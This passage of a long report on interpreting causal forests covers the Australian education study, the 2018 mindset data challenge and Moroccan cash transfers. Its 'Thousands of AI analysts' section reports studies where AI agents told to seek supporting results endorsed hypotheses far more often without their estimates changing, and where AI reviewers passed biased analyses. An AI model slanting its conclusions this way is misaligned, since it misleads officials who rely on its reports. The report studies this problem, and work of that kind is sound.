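| Education | $9 ($256) | $2,971 ($2,185) |
| Income | −$716 ($535) | $413 ($1,792) |

None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero, but most are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the −$716 estimate runs from about −$1,760 to +$330, so the test does not rule out a false effect nearly a third as large as the main estimate.

These tests can expose coding mistakes and poorly fitting nuisance models, but a failed test does not necessarily show what is wrong. In both versions, estimates made with shuffled incomes still varied with people's actual level of education, which should not happen. The preprint attributes this to the model that predicts education, whereas the published article refers to problems in the outcome model.

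Shuffling the treatment does not reveal a missing confounder. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobseekers, trained people worked 2.52 months more than untrained people, although the true effect was 1.5 months. If an analyst shuffled the training records, this gap would fall to about zero, because shuffling also breaks the link between age and training. The biased comparison would therefore pass the test. Bad controls can also pass, because shuffled education is no longer connected with occupation.

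The published article adds a check that shows poor overlap between graduates and non-graduates. Many respondents had such a low predicted chance of holding a degree that the data contain no graduates with similar scores, so the forest has to extrapolate for these respondents. Rehill and Biddle suggest repeating the analysis without them, but an official would then have no estimate for some of the people least likely to go to university.

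### SHAP values

SHAP values divide one person's estimate among the variables in the model. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the payoff is the gap between the person's estimated effect and the average effect. The share of variable j is

φ_j = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of variables that come before j in an ordering, and v(S) is the average estimate when only the person's values for S are known.

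In the jobseeker example, the estimated effect for a woman under 40 is 3 months, and the average effect is 1.5. Knowing only that she is a woman raises the estimate to 1.8, and adding her age brings it to 3, so in this order sex contributes 0.3 and age 1.2. Starting with her age gives 2.4, so age contributes 0.9 and sex 0.6. Averaging each contribution over the two orders gives the SHAP values, 0.45 for sex and 1.05 for age.

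These numbers depend on how SHAP averages over unknown variables. The 1.8 is the average for actual women, who are older than the men in this example. Another common version of SHAP averages over the ages of the whole population instead, and gives 0.5 for sex and 1.0 for age. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) warn in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that this choice produces competing answers, especially when variables correlate strongly.

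In the preprint, the SHAP plot suggested that men gained more from education than women, middle-aged people gained more than younger or older ones, and people whose parents had high-status jobs gained more than others. For one man born in 1963, the estimate was almost double the average, mostly because of his age and sex. In the published article, men again gained more and younger people less, but having a father with a high-status job seemed to lower the benefit. The two versions studied different treatments, a degree and an extra year of education, so both patterns could be real, but the plots had no standard errors, so an official could not tell whether they were.

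The plots also describe a different forest from the one that produced the estimates. TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models, works only when a model's prediction is the sum or average of its trees' predictions. The grf forest instead pools data across trees before it divides covariance by variance to get an effect. Suppose one tree gives a covariance of 2 and a variance of 1, an effect of 2, while another gives 1 and 0.25, an effect of 4. The average effect is 3, but pooling gives (2 + 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4. Rehill and Biddle therefore computed SHAP values from a separate EconML forest, with only 1,000 trees to save time. They report that the maintainers of grf question whether SHAP suits causal forests at all.

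The number of SHAP values is another difficulty. With 15,360 people and 34 variables, there are about 522,000, each describing one person. They can help an analyst spot a bad control, which would probably appear among the most influential variables, but an official could easily miss the pattern that matters.

### Counting splits

grf's measure of variable importance is much simpler. The software counts how often the trees split on each variable, gives more weight to splits near the top of a tree and by default ignores those below the fourth level. It scales the totals so they add up to one. The preprint reports one set of importance figures in its main text and quite different ones in an appendix.

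| Variable | Preprint, main text | Preprint, appendix | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.524 | 0.054 | 0.234 |
| Sex | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Father's occupation, six codings added up | 0.096 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Mother's occupation, six codings added up | 0.083 | 0.213 | 0.259 |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

The appendix probably comes from a different run, because it includes two variables missing from the main text: years since full-time education and the age at which a person retired or intends to retire. The first has the highest importance in the appendix, at 0.149, and is clearly a bad control because, together with date of birth, it nearly determines how long a person studied.

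The measure gives no direction. Patinier and colleagues note that it can also favour variables with many possible values and understate those with only two. A tree can split on date of birth repeatedly, at different dates, but once it has separated women from men, it cannot split on sex again on that branch.

Correlated variables also split importance among themselves. HILDA codes each parent's occupation in six ways, and no single coding of the mother's occupation scores above 0.080 in the published article. The six scores add up to 0.259, more than the score for date of birth. The sum only roughly indicates how one combined variable would score, but a reader of the ranked list would probably underrate the importance of the mother's occupation.

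Rehill and Biddle see variable importance as a starting point for further analysis. It is little help in judging whether a model has misled anyone. A forest might split often on ethnicity because of a language barrier the government could remove, or split rarely on it even though such a barrier exists.

### The best linear projection

The best linear projection looks like an ordinary regression with the doubly robust scores as the outcome, so many policy analysts can read it. The preprint's projection covers the five variables with the highest importance and has separate terms for countries. Four results were significant at the 5% level.

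| Characteristic | Difference in the gain from a year of education (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Female | −$2,954 ($713) |
| Born ten years later | −$475 ($146) |
| Father's occupational status ten points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +$393 ($157) |
| Born in the Philippines | +$7,255 ($2,296) |

The effect differs between women and men by about half its average size. In the linear projection, dates of birth would have to be 62 years apart to produce the same difference. Yet date of birth has six times the importance of sex when importance is measured by split counts, so an official who read importance as the size of the difference would wrongly rank date of birth above sex.

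A straight line through all ages can also be nearly flat when age matters a great deal. This can happen if the effect of education is largest in middle age, as the preprint's SHAP plot suggests. The projection misses interactions too, such as a gap between women and men that opens only after age 30. In three simulations by Patinier and colleagues in which effects depended on an interaction, the projection reproduced 45%, 11% and 3% of the variation in the forest's estimates.

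The published article reports a projection onto date of birth, the parents' occupational status and country of birth. Only date of birth is significant, with a gain from a degree about $2,000 smaller for people born ten years later. Sex, which ranked 19th of 33 in the split counts, is not in the regression. The projection therefore does not estimate how much less women gain, although the SHAP plot in the same article suggests that they do gain less. This is a realistic way for a sensitive attribute to disappear from a report. A measure that tends to undervalue two-valued variables gives it a low rank, and the analyst summarises the variables near the top, so it is left out without anyone deleting it for the sake of fairness. By Rehill and Biddle's own definition, such a report could be unfair to an official who cares about the difference between men and women.

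### One tree instead of 50,000

People can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, so it is natural to look for one tree that can stand in for the forest. Stefan Wager, one of the inventors of the causal forest, has suggested choosing the tree with the lowest R-loss:

R-loss = (1/n) · Σ [(Y_i − m(X_i)) − (W_i − e(X_i)) · τ̂(X_i)]²

The loss is the average squared error when using the estimated effects to predict income residuals from education residuals. For the full forest it is about 3,521 million, or about $59,000 after taking the square root. It is this large mostly because incomes differ for many reasons unrelated to the effect of education. Differences between models look small next to this total, so the table shows only the loss that each model adds.

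| Model in the preprint | R-loss above that of 50,000 trees (millions) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 trees | −0.03 |
| 1,000 trees | 2.5 |
| 100 trees | 10.4 |
| 10 trees | 100.4 |
| 1 tree | 111.2 |
| 1 distilled tree | 10.6 |

The single tree's estimates differed from the forest's by more than 50% on average in the preprint and by 107% in the published article. A few people with small forest estimates can inflate these averages. If the forest's estimate of someone's gain is $100 and the tree's is $1,000, the difference is 900%. But the tree also did worse on the R-loss, and it is clearly a poor substitute for the forest here. Both comparisons treat the large forest as the standard, though an estimate that agrees with it could still be wrong.

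Distillation first trains a complex model, the teacher, and then fits a simple one, the student, to the teacher's predictions instead of the raw data. The distilled tree had less than a tenth of the single tree's added loss. In the published article, it reproduced the forest's estimates better than a forest of 100 trees did, though not as well as one of 1,000.

*Distilling Interpretable Causal Trees from Causal Forests* (Rehill, 2024) describes a method that begins by training a causal forest. The analyst then fits a tree of limited depth to the forest's estimates on half of the sample, minimizing the mean squared difference. Finally, the analyst discards the tree's predictions and uses doubly robust scores from the other half to estimate the average effect in each leaf. Each leaf's estimate therefore has a standard error, which SHAP plots and split counts lack.

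A causal forest suits this role because its estimates are much less noisy than individual incomes, and each person's estimate comes from trees that did not use that person's data. The student can also use any variable at any split, while each split in a forest's trees is limited to a random selection. Rehill also replaces the usual algorithm, which chooses one split at a time, with an evolutionary one that can improve all the splits together. This would take too long for thousands of trees but is practical for one.

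In most simulations with noisy data or many correlated variables, the distilled tree was more accurate than the forest it was distilled from. The tree still has only a few leaves, and because it is trained on the forest's output, it cannot find differences between groups that the forest missed.

### Two methods from 2026

Patinier and colleagues propose a closer replacement for SHAP, called CausalTreeHFD. It first builds a forest whose estimate really is the average of the estimates of its trees. It then divides each estimate into a constant, one term for each variable and one for each pair of variables:

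τ(x) = τ₀ + Σ τ_j(x_j) + Σ τ_jk(x_j, x_k)

The term for a pair of variables averages zero at every value of either variable, so it contains only what their separate terms cannot explain. For the woman under 40 in the jobseeker example, the result is 3 = 1.5 + 0.5 (sex) + 1 (age), so the pair's term is zero.

When the method was applied to the survey experiment about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", political views accounted for 52% of the variation in estimated effects, party identification for 23% and years of education for 7%. Political views and party identification also ranked highest by split counts, but the counts understated the importance of political views and exaggerated that of minor variables.

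An explanation can closely match a forest's estimates even when those estimates are inaccurate. In a simulation with correlated characteristics, the decomposition matched 96% of the variation in the forest's estimates, but the forest captured only about 40% of the variation in the true effects. The method also gives no measure of uncertainty. Patinier and colleagues warn that it may produce spurious discoveries in small datasets.

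*Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) addresses another source of confusion, which is that a tree may split on a variable either because effects differ or because treated and untreated people differ in a way that biases the estimate. Ihlo and Behr construct an example of six people on whom a treatment has no effect. Treatment is more common among those who would do well anyway, so a simple comparison shows a gain of one-third. The splitting rule of the original causal forest picks an irrelevant variable and reports an effect of one-half for four of the six. Ihlo and Behr's rule gives each split two scores, one for differences in effect and one for the bias the split removes. In this example, it chooses the confounder, estimates zero on both sides and labels the split as a correction.

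The centring step in grf deals with the same problem by removing confounding before growing the trees, but it works only as well as the nuisance models. Date of birth is an obvious confounder in the Australian data, since younger generations have stayed in education longer and pay changes with age. Part of date of birth's 0.524 could be leftover confounding rather than a difference in effect. The odd results after shuffling income make this more plausible but do not prove it.

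### When a group has an importance of zero

In the main results of both versions, Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin ranks last among the variables, with an importance of 0.000. This means only that the trees hardly ever split on this variable in their top four levels, which could happen even if returns to education differed greatly between Indigenous and other Australians. A reader could easily misread the figure as showing that Indigenous Australians gain as much from education as everyone else.

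One reason is that the splitting rule multiplies the squared gap in effects by the sizes of both groups, so a split that separates a small group scores low. Neither version of the Australian study reports the number of Indigenous respondents. In the 2021 census about 3% of Australians identified as Indigenous, so suppose the sample has the same share. The product of the shares is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, compared with 0.25 for a split into equal halves. To score as well as the $2,954 gap between women and men, the gap between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people would have to be 2.9 times as large, or about $8,700.

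Suppose Indigenous people gained nothing from an extra year of education. Since the average over everyone is $5,753, the gap between them and everyone else would be about $5,900. A split on sex would still score twice as high as a split on Indigenous status, so the trees could easily leave Indigenous people grouped with everyone else. As with group B in the two training plans, the estimate for an Indigenous respondent would then depend mostly on other people's data, and it could look normal.

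The estimate for the group as a whole would also be imprecise. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If incomes and education vary as much within the group as outside it, the standard error for a group that is 3% of the sample is √(1/0.03) = 5.8 times as large, or about $1,800 instead of $316.

| | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| People in a 3% group | 461 | 236 |
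| Standard error for the group | $1,800 | $11,600 |
| 95% interval if the estimate equals the overall average | $2,200 to $9,300 | −$2,200 to $43,100 |

With the preprint's sample, a conventional test would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap only if the true gap were at least about $5,200, or 90% of the average effect. The published article's sample is smaller, too small even to establish that a degree raises the income of Indigenous people.

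The parents' occupation could also act as a proxy for Indigenous origin, as part-time work did for sex among the jobseekers, so that the trees need not split on Indigenous origin itself.

An analyst can average the doubly robust scores of the Indigenous respondents however the trees split the data. Reporting that average with its 95% interval, such as $5,000 with an interval from $1,500 to $8,500 (invented figures), would show an official how little the survey reveals about the group. Combining several waves of HILDA would add information, but many of the same people answer every year, so recruiting more Indigenous respondents would probably help more.

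### Usability and accountability

Rehill and Biddle treat usability and accountability as separate purposes of transparency. Usability includes helping analysts and officials catch a model's mistakes. Accountability means that the government may owe an explanation to the people affected, and that someone should have to answer for what goes wrong.

SHAP values could help a respondent check whether the model's treatment of their own case makes sense, but they cannot show how a minister used the model, including which estimates the minister took as evidence of a general pattern and which they ignored. Holding officials accountable for a policy based on a causal model requires a record of their reasoning as well as an explanation of the causal forest.

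The two purposes can also conflict. Critics of a minister who relies only on a linear projection need to understand the projection, but not the 50,000 trees. If better tools let the minister act on complicated interactions between many variables, critics need equally powerful tools to follow the argument. Only experiments with people can show whether officials decide better with such explanations.

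Rehill's view that usability matters more is reasonable where a model has only indirect power and an official can question the analyst. But people in a small group cannot commission another analysis and may not learn that the forest did not use their group membership. Accountability to them could begin with a published table of every sensitive group's size, estimated effect and confidence interval, including groups with an importance of zero. Officials could also use it to see where the evidence is too limited to support a decision.

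Rehill and Biddle also recommend using causal machine learning only where it adds something to simpler methods, such as when nobody has a good theory of who will gain. A search through 34 variables for unexpected differences may meet that condition. But if a government already wants to compare Indigenous students with others, an ordinary regression with an interaction term would address the question directly, and the public could check it much more easily.

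## The school mindset data challenge: eight analyses of one dataset

We can't check the forest's estimates against the true return to education in Australia, because nobody knows it. A data challenge at the 2018 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference made such a check possible by using artificial data. The organisers generated the data from a formula they had written for the effect of a school lesson, then asked teams of researchers whether the lesson worked and for whom. *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (Carvalho, Feller and colleagues, 2019) compares the eight written entries with the formula. The teams came close to the true average effect but disagreed about which pupils gained more. An official who cares about fairness needs to know both the average effect and which pupils gain more.

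### The lesson and the formula

The data are modelled on a randomised trial in American public high schools, the National Study of Learning Mindsets. In autumn 2015, the trial's lesson taught ninth-graders that they can strengthen their intellectual ability, like a muscle, by making an effort, asking for help and trying new strategies, as *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) explains. Psychologists call the opposite belief, that intelligence never changes, a fixed mindset.

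The artificial dataset has 10,391 pupils in 76 schools. It records each pupil's race or ethnicity, gender and expectation of success, and whether they would be the first in their family to go to college. It also records six facts about each school, including past achievement and how fixed its pupils' mindsets were before the lesson. The outcome is a measure of achievement with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The organisers made pupils who would have done well anyway more likely to get the lesson, so a simple comparison gives an effect of about 0.30 instead of the true 0.24. The data include every confounder.

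The true effect for a pupil in school j is

τ = 0.228 + 0.05 · [school's fixed-mindset score below 0.07] − 0.05 · [school's achievement score below −0.69] − 0.08 · [pupil in one of three racial or ethnic categories] + γ_j

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term, γ_j, is a random amount for each school with a standard deviation of 0.105. Without it, effects range from 0.10 to 0.28, and with it from −0.08 to 0.53. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between schools that nothing in the data explains.

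### Who gained, according to eight teams

The organisers asked how the effect varied with two school characteristics, fixed mindsets and past achievement. They offered two hypotheses about achievement, that the effect was largest in middling schools or that it fell as achievement rose, but neither was true.

| Team | Main method | Average effect (95% interval) | As mindsets become more fixed, the effect | As achievement rises, the effect |
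|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True formula* | | *0.24* | *falls* | *rises* |
| Athey and Wager | Causal forest | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | falls, but not significantly after correction | does not change |
| Carnegie and colleagues | Bayesian regression trees | 0.25 (0.23 to 0.27) | falls | rises |
| Johansson | Neural networks and others | 0.27 (0.22 to 0.31) | falls | does not change |
| Keele and Pimentel | Matching | 0.27 (0.25 to 0.30) | falls, with overlapping intervals | is lower in the bottom fifth |
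| Keller and colleagues | Matching | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.30) | varies, direction unclear | may peak in the middle |
| Künzel and colleagues | Combination of several methods | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.27) | rises | does not change |
| Parikh and colleagues | Matching | 0.26 (0.25 to 0.26) | rises, then falls | may peak in the middle |
| Zhao and Panigrahi | Penalised regression | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) | falls, but not significantly after correction | does not change |

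All eight estimates of the average effect are slightly too high. The teams analyzed data on the same pupils, so a chance imbalance or some leftover confounding would push every estimate in the same direction. Averaging the eight gives 0.26, which is no more accurate than a typical entry. Agreement among analysts who share a dataset is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Two of the intervals miss the true value. One dataset can't show whether those methods generally give intervals that are too narrow, because even a good method misses occasionally. Checking that would take many datasets with known effects, such as the 9,000 created for ACIC's 2026 data challenge.

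Only two teams (Carnegie and colleagues, and Keele and Pimentel) got both school characteristics roughly right. Carvalho and colleagues write that no two methods found effects varying in opposite directions, but their own table includes a result from Künzel and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with this. Carvalho and colleagues, like Athey and Wager, also describe the direction for fixed mindsets backwards in one sentence, so a reader who skipped the formula and the test output could reach the opposite conclusion.

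The largest difference in the formula, 0.08, is between racial and ethnic groups. Carvalho and colleagues mention no team that found it, and Athey and Wager reported no variation in the effect beyond that linked to fixed mindsets. An official who relied on their entry would have assumed that the lesson worked equally well for every racial and ethnic group.

Seven teams reported that the effect depended on whether a school was urban, suburban or rural, although location is not in the formula. The effect really was smaller in one type of area, because schools there tended to have more fixed mindsets and lower achievement. Like the gap between women and men in Job Corps, this pattern could help an official decide where to offer the lesson, but it does not show that location causes the difference.

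Some teams also found larger gains among pupils who expected to succeed, but this difference probably isn't real. Pupils with the highest expectations score about 0.96 points above those with the lowest, with or without the lesson, and were more likely to get it. If the treated pupils in a group would still be 0.05 ahead of the untreated ones without the lesson, even after adjustment, the estimated gain for that group is 0.05 too high. That error is as large as the true difference by achievement. Teams could make this mistake and still get the average effect nearly right. Carvalho and colleagues recommend checking within each group that treated and untreated pupils are comparable, which few entries did.

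### Pupils or schools as the unit

Athey and Wager treated the data as a sample of schools and gave each school equal weight, because they wanted results that would hold in schools outside the study. They averaged the doubly robust scores within each school and calculated the standard error from the spread of the 76 averages. The standard deviation of those averages is about 0.18, so the standard error is 0.18/√76 ≈ 0.02 and the 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the estimate.

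They grew the forest on the same principle, which statisticians call clustering. For each tree, they randomly sampled schools and then pupils within those schools. They calculated each pupil's estimate using only trees grown without anyone from that pupil's school.

Athey and Wager then tested whether the forest had found real differences. They split pupils at the median estimate and compared average effects in the two halves. The upper half gained 0.053 more, with a margin of error of 0.071, so the difference could be zero. Their other general test is the regression

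Y_i − m(X_i) = β₁ · τ̄ · (W_i − e(X_i)) + β₂ · (τ̂(X_i) − τ̄) · (W_i − e(X_i)) + error

where τ̄ is the mean of the forest's estimates. If β₂ is 1, the estimates are spread out by the right amount, and if it is 0, their spread says nothing about who gains more. Athey and Wager obtained 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31. At face value, a pupil whose estimate is 0.10 above average would really gain about 0.03 more than average, but the data do not rule out that the whole spread is noise.

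A narrower test was more successful, finding that schools with more fixed mindsets than the median gained 0.12 less than the others (95% interval 0.04 to 0.19, p = 0.0035). Athey and Wager note that this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Counting all 28 columns of data gives a p-value of 0.10, while counting only the two characteristics that the organisers had named in advance gives 0.007. Athey and Wager took the result seriously because it concerned one of those two. For achievement, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.12, and the data were too noisy to detect a real difference of 0.05.

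When they repeated the analysis without clustering, the interval for the average effect was about half as wide, the forest's estimates had almost six times the variance, and the test for differences was clearly significant. In one school, the unclustered estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.36, while the clustered estimate was about 0.2. The forest had probably learned the random school effects. The trees can isolate a school using a few school-level numbers, and then attribute its random effect to those numbers.

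Athey and Wager confirmed this by training unclustered forests on four-fifths of the schools and testing them on the rest, where they no longer found evidence of differences (the t-statistic was 0.058). An official choosing among new schools would have learned nothing from the apparent differences, and could not have known this from the unclustered output.

### Error in the nuisance models

Rehill and Biddle have a different reason for thinking that causal forest intervals are too narrow. The intervals do not account for error in the two nuisance models, so they think the method distinguishes between people less finely than the intervals suggest. The theoretical reply is that this error is second-order because, as with the doubly robust score, only products of small errors affect the estimate.

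To see why, let δ_m be the error in a group's predicted outcome, δ_e the error in its predicted chance of treatment, and v = e(1 − e) the variance of treatment. With plenty of data, the residual regression gives

(τ · v + δ_m · δ_e) / (v + δ_e²)

instead of τ. Suppose the true effect is 0.25 and half the group gets the lesson, so that v is also 0.25. If both errors are 0.05, the estimate is 0.257. If both are 0.10, it is 0.279. Doubling the errors makes the bias about four times as large.

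Athey and Wager give the conditions for the simplest case, in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Both errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, so that their product shrinks faster than sampling error, which falls at the rate n^(−1/2). The observations must be independent, overlap must be good, and the nuisance predictions for each person must come from models fitted without that person's data.

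With 10,391 pupils, n^(−1/4) is about 0.10 and n^(−1/2) is about 0.01. But pupils in the same school are not independent, and the nuisance models have data on school characteristics from only 76 schools.

The reply is convincing for the average effect but less so for differences between groups, because errors that cancel out over the whole population may not cancel within a group. A bias of 0.029 is small compared with an effect of 0.25, but it is more than half of the 0.05 difference by achievement. Rehill and Biddle's objection is therefore strongest for the comparisons on which their definition of fairness depends. But in these data, ignoring schools probably did far more than nuisance error to make the intervals too narrow.

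Athey and Wager tested the effect of nuisance error by replacing their model of who gets the lesson with the overall share of treated pupils. The estimated average effect hardly changed, because the outcome model already captured the main confounder. They then simulated 1,000 people on whom a treatment had no effect, with one variable that influenced treatment more than it influenced the outcome. Here the same substitution produced a false effect of 0.22, with a margin of error of 0.14. With a proper treatment model, the estimate was 0.125 and its interval included zero.

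A large benchmark suggests that methods with good theoretical properties do not always produce good estimates. *Do contemporary causal inference models capture real-world heterogeneity?* tested 16 methods on 12 datasets and 43,200 variants of them. In 62% of cases, the estimates had a larger mean squared error than an estimate of zero effect for everyone. Methods designed so that errors in the nuisance estimates have only a second-order effect on the result beat the others only 30% of the time.

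An analyst can roughly estimate nuisance error by refitting the forest with different nuisance models. A more thorough check is to resample whole schools and repeat every step each time, including fitting the nuisance models.

### Errors at the edges of the data

Even perfect nuisance models would not make every estimate reliable. Cattaneo and colleagues explain why single causal trees end up with tiny leaves. If effects do not vary, the tree splits only on noise, and the largest chance differences tend to appear when a split separates a few people at the edge of the data from everyone else.

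They prove that the largest error anywhere in the population can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. For example, it can shrink more slowly than n^(−0.05), which falls only from 0.71 to 0.50 as the sample grows from 1,000 to a million. The usual rate, n^(−1/2), falls from 0.032 to 0.001 over the same range. Honesty improves the rate only by a factor of √(log log n), which is about 1.4 for 1,000 people and 1.6 for a million.

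In a simulation with 1,000 people and two characteristics, errors were smallest for people in the middle of the range. They grew towards the edges and with each extra level of the tree. Cattaneo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from an American job-training trial, after shuffling participants' characteristics to remove any link with the outcome. Officials often worry most about people at the edges, such as the oldest or the poorest.

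These results concern single trees. By default, the grf software limits how lopsided a split can be. This avoids the worst cases but can prevent a tree from isolating a small group in one step. Nobody has yet proved that the usual confidence intervals are valid for forests without such a limit.

### A confounder nobody recorded

Confidence intervals don't account for confounders missing from the data. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Carvalho and colleagues name three teams that attempted one.

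A simple version needs only multiplication. Suppose that having a supportive parent raises achievement by 0.3, and that such parents are at most 20 percentage points more or less common among treated pupils than among untreated pupils with the same records. The bias is then at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Athey and Wager estimate an average effect of 0.25, so before allowing for sampling error, the true average could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.31, and the lesson would raise achievement even at the low end.

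The gap of 0.12 between the two kinds of school is less secure than the average effect. A hidden confounder too weak to overturn the average effect could still bias the estimate upwards in one kind of school and downwards in the other, so the true gap could be anything from zero to 0.24.

### Thousands of AI analysts

Eight teams tried only a few of the analyses a competent researcher might have chosen. In 2026, several research groups explored many more by having AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) analyse the same data repeatedly.

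Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but the conclusions varied widely. Agents urged to hunt for supporting results backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor judged a third of all runs invalid, and removing these narrowed the differences without eliminating them.

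In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs but did not ask for any particular result. When the agents analysed whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with such views. Another AI reviewed the analyses of this and three other questions and passed 86% of them, so a reader would have had trouble telling which reports to distrust.

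*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same immigration question and found that an anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. One reason may be that Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models and report one, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the models that the agents ran. But when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed, so an official who read only the conclusions would have been misled.

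A few choices can account for most of the disagreement between analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation in estimates. Peer review by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but largely because the agents copied those reports, so their agreement added little evidence.

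Even identical instructions can lead to different answers. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

None of these experiments examined which groups gain most from a policy. The 2018 challenge suggests that results would vary more for that question than for average effects. More capable agents would not necessarily agree more, since much of the variation comes from choices with no single right answer.

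Miao and colleagues' agents ran analyses for about $1.68 each. At that price, a ministry could order 100 analyses and publish the one it liked best, or publish the whole distribution of results. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. A low m-value would mean that the published result is unusual, but not necessarily wrong.

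### What an honest report would contain

Suppose a government can afford to give the lesson in one more school. It must choose between two schools of equal size, one where pupils' mindsets are more fixed than the median and one where they are less fixed. The table shows the evidence, using Athey and Wager's estimates and the example of the supportive parents.

| | Average effect | How much less pupils gain where mindsets are more fixed |
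|---|---|---|
| Estimate (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.19) |
| The other seven teams | 0.25 to 0.27 | Four agree on the direction, one finds the opposite, one finds a rise and then a fall, and one is unclear |
| Range with the hidden confounder, before sampling error | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.24 |

These estimates imply an effect of about 0.31 in the school where mindsets are less fixed and 0.19 in the other. An official would choose the school where mindsets are more fixed only if they gave its pupils a welfare weight above 1.6. Taking the average effect as given, the 95% interval for the gap puts that threshold between 1.2 and 2.3, and the hidden confounder alone could put it anywhere from 1.0 to 2.8. The evidence is therefore clear enough for an official who uses a weight of 3, but not for one who uses 1.5.

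The report should give these figures for every racial and ethnic group, for the same reason as with Indigenous Australians. According to the formula, pupils in three categories gain about 0.15 in a school where others gain 0.23, before the random school effect is added. If places are scarce, an official has reason to give these pupils priority only if he weights their gains more than about 1.5 times as heavily as other pupils' gains. A report that assumed equal effects would put this threshold at 1 and mislead every official whose weight is between 1 and 1.5.

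The weights matter much less if the government can afford to give every pupil the lesson. Johansson's entry, *Machine Learning Analysis of Heterogeneity in the Effect of Student Mindset Interventions* (2018), estimated that almost every pupil would benefit from the lesson, and the formula gives the same result.

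## Cash transfers in Morocco and Kenya: size of effect against need

Few governments can give every household a large sum of money, so someone has to decide who receives a cash transfer. One option is to rank households by the estimated effect of the transfer. In trials in Morocco and Kenya, poorer families seem to have gained less than better-off ones on the outcomes that researchers studied most closely. An official could take this as a reason to help poorer families less or to help them differently, and the estimates are consistent with either.

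### Labels and conditions in Morocco

Morocco began the Tayssir programme in 2008 to keep children in school and relieve poverty. Its trial randomly assigned areas to a control group or to one of four kinds of payment. One of these, the labelled transfer, was presented as money for education, and parents enrolled through the local school head, but nobody enforced attendance. The other three required children to attend school and differed in how the programme monitored attendance. In the original evaluation, published in 2015, Benhassine and colleagues found that the payments greatly improved attendance and that adding conditions made almost no difference.

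Rehill and Biddle (2024), in *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, reanalysed children's scores on a short maths test given in the trial. The test covers recognising digits and numbers, subtraction and division, and is scored from 0 to 4.

| Group | Households | Effect compared with no payment (standard error) | Effect compared with the labelled transfer (standard error) |
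|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 735 | | |
| Labelled transfer | 1,684 | +0.131 (0.044) | |
| Conditional, monitored by teachers | 1,309 | +0.081 (0.051) | −0.066 (0.047) |
| Conditional, monitored by teachers and inspectors | 1,199 | −0.007 (0.060) | −0.157 (0.054) |
| Conditional, monitored by fingerprint readers | 1,217 | +0.115 (0.058) | −0.043 (0.049) |

Together, the payments raised scores by 0.086 points (standard error 0.030), about 2% of the scale. Children scored an average of 0.086 points lower under the conditional transfers than under the labelled one (standard error 0.037). Of the conditional versions, only the one with inspectors was clearly worse on its own. The fingerprint readers were out of order for most of the study, so most families in the fingerprint group in effect received a labelled transfer.

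A label can work because people tend to spend money on the purpose attached to it. Rehill and Biddle cite a study of Britain's winter fuel payment in which households spent 41% of the payment on fuel but only 3% of their other income. But some Moroccan families may have thought the labelled transfer was conditional, in which case its advantage would shrink once they learned that nobody was checking.

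### What the couscous split means

The survey had 1,936 usable variables from before the programme, including each child's activity in every half-hour of the previous day. Rehill and Biddle used these variables to train a causal forest of 10,000 trees. They then summarised the forest in one distilled tree, which they picked from 1,000 candidates for its fit to the forest's estimates.

The tree comparing payment with no payment splits first on how much the family had spent on couscous in the past month. Children in families that spent at least 21 dirhams gained 0.243 points (standard error 0.056), and the rest gained 0.075 (standard error 0.025). Among the families that spent more, the children who gained most, by 0.444 points (standard error 0.110), were mainly those who had been studying or doing household work between 5 and 5.30 in the afternoon.

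Eating couscous does not itself improve arithmetic, but families that spend more on it may be larger, may buy their food instead of growing it, or may have enough to eat. These possibilities call for different policies, but in the data they are correlated with one another and with income and schooling. When dozens of variables measure roughly the same thing, the tree splits on whichever fits slightly better in one sample, and a tree fitted to a new sample might split first on spending on transport.

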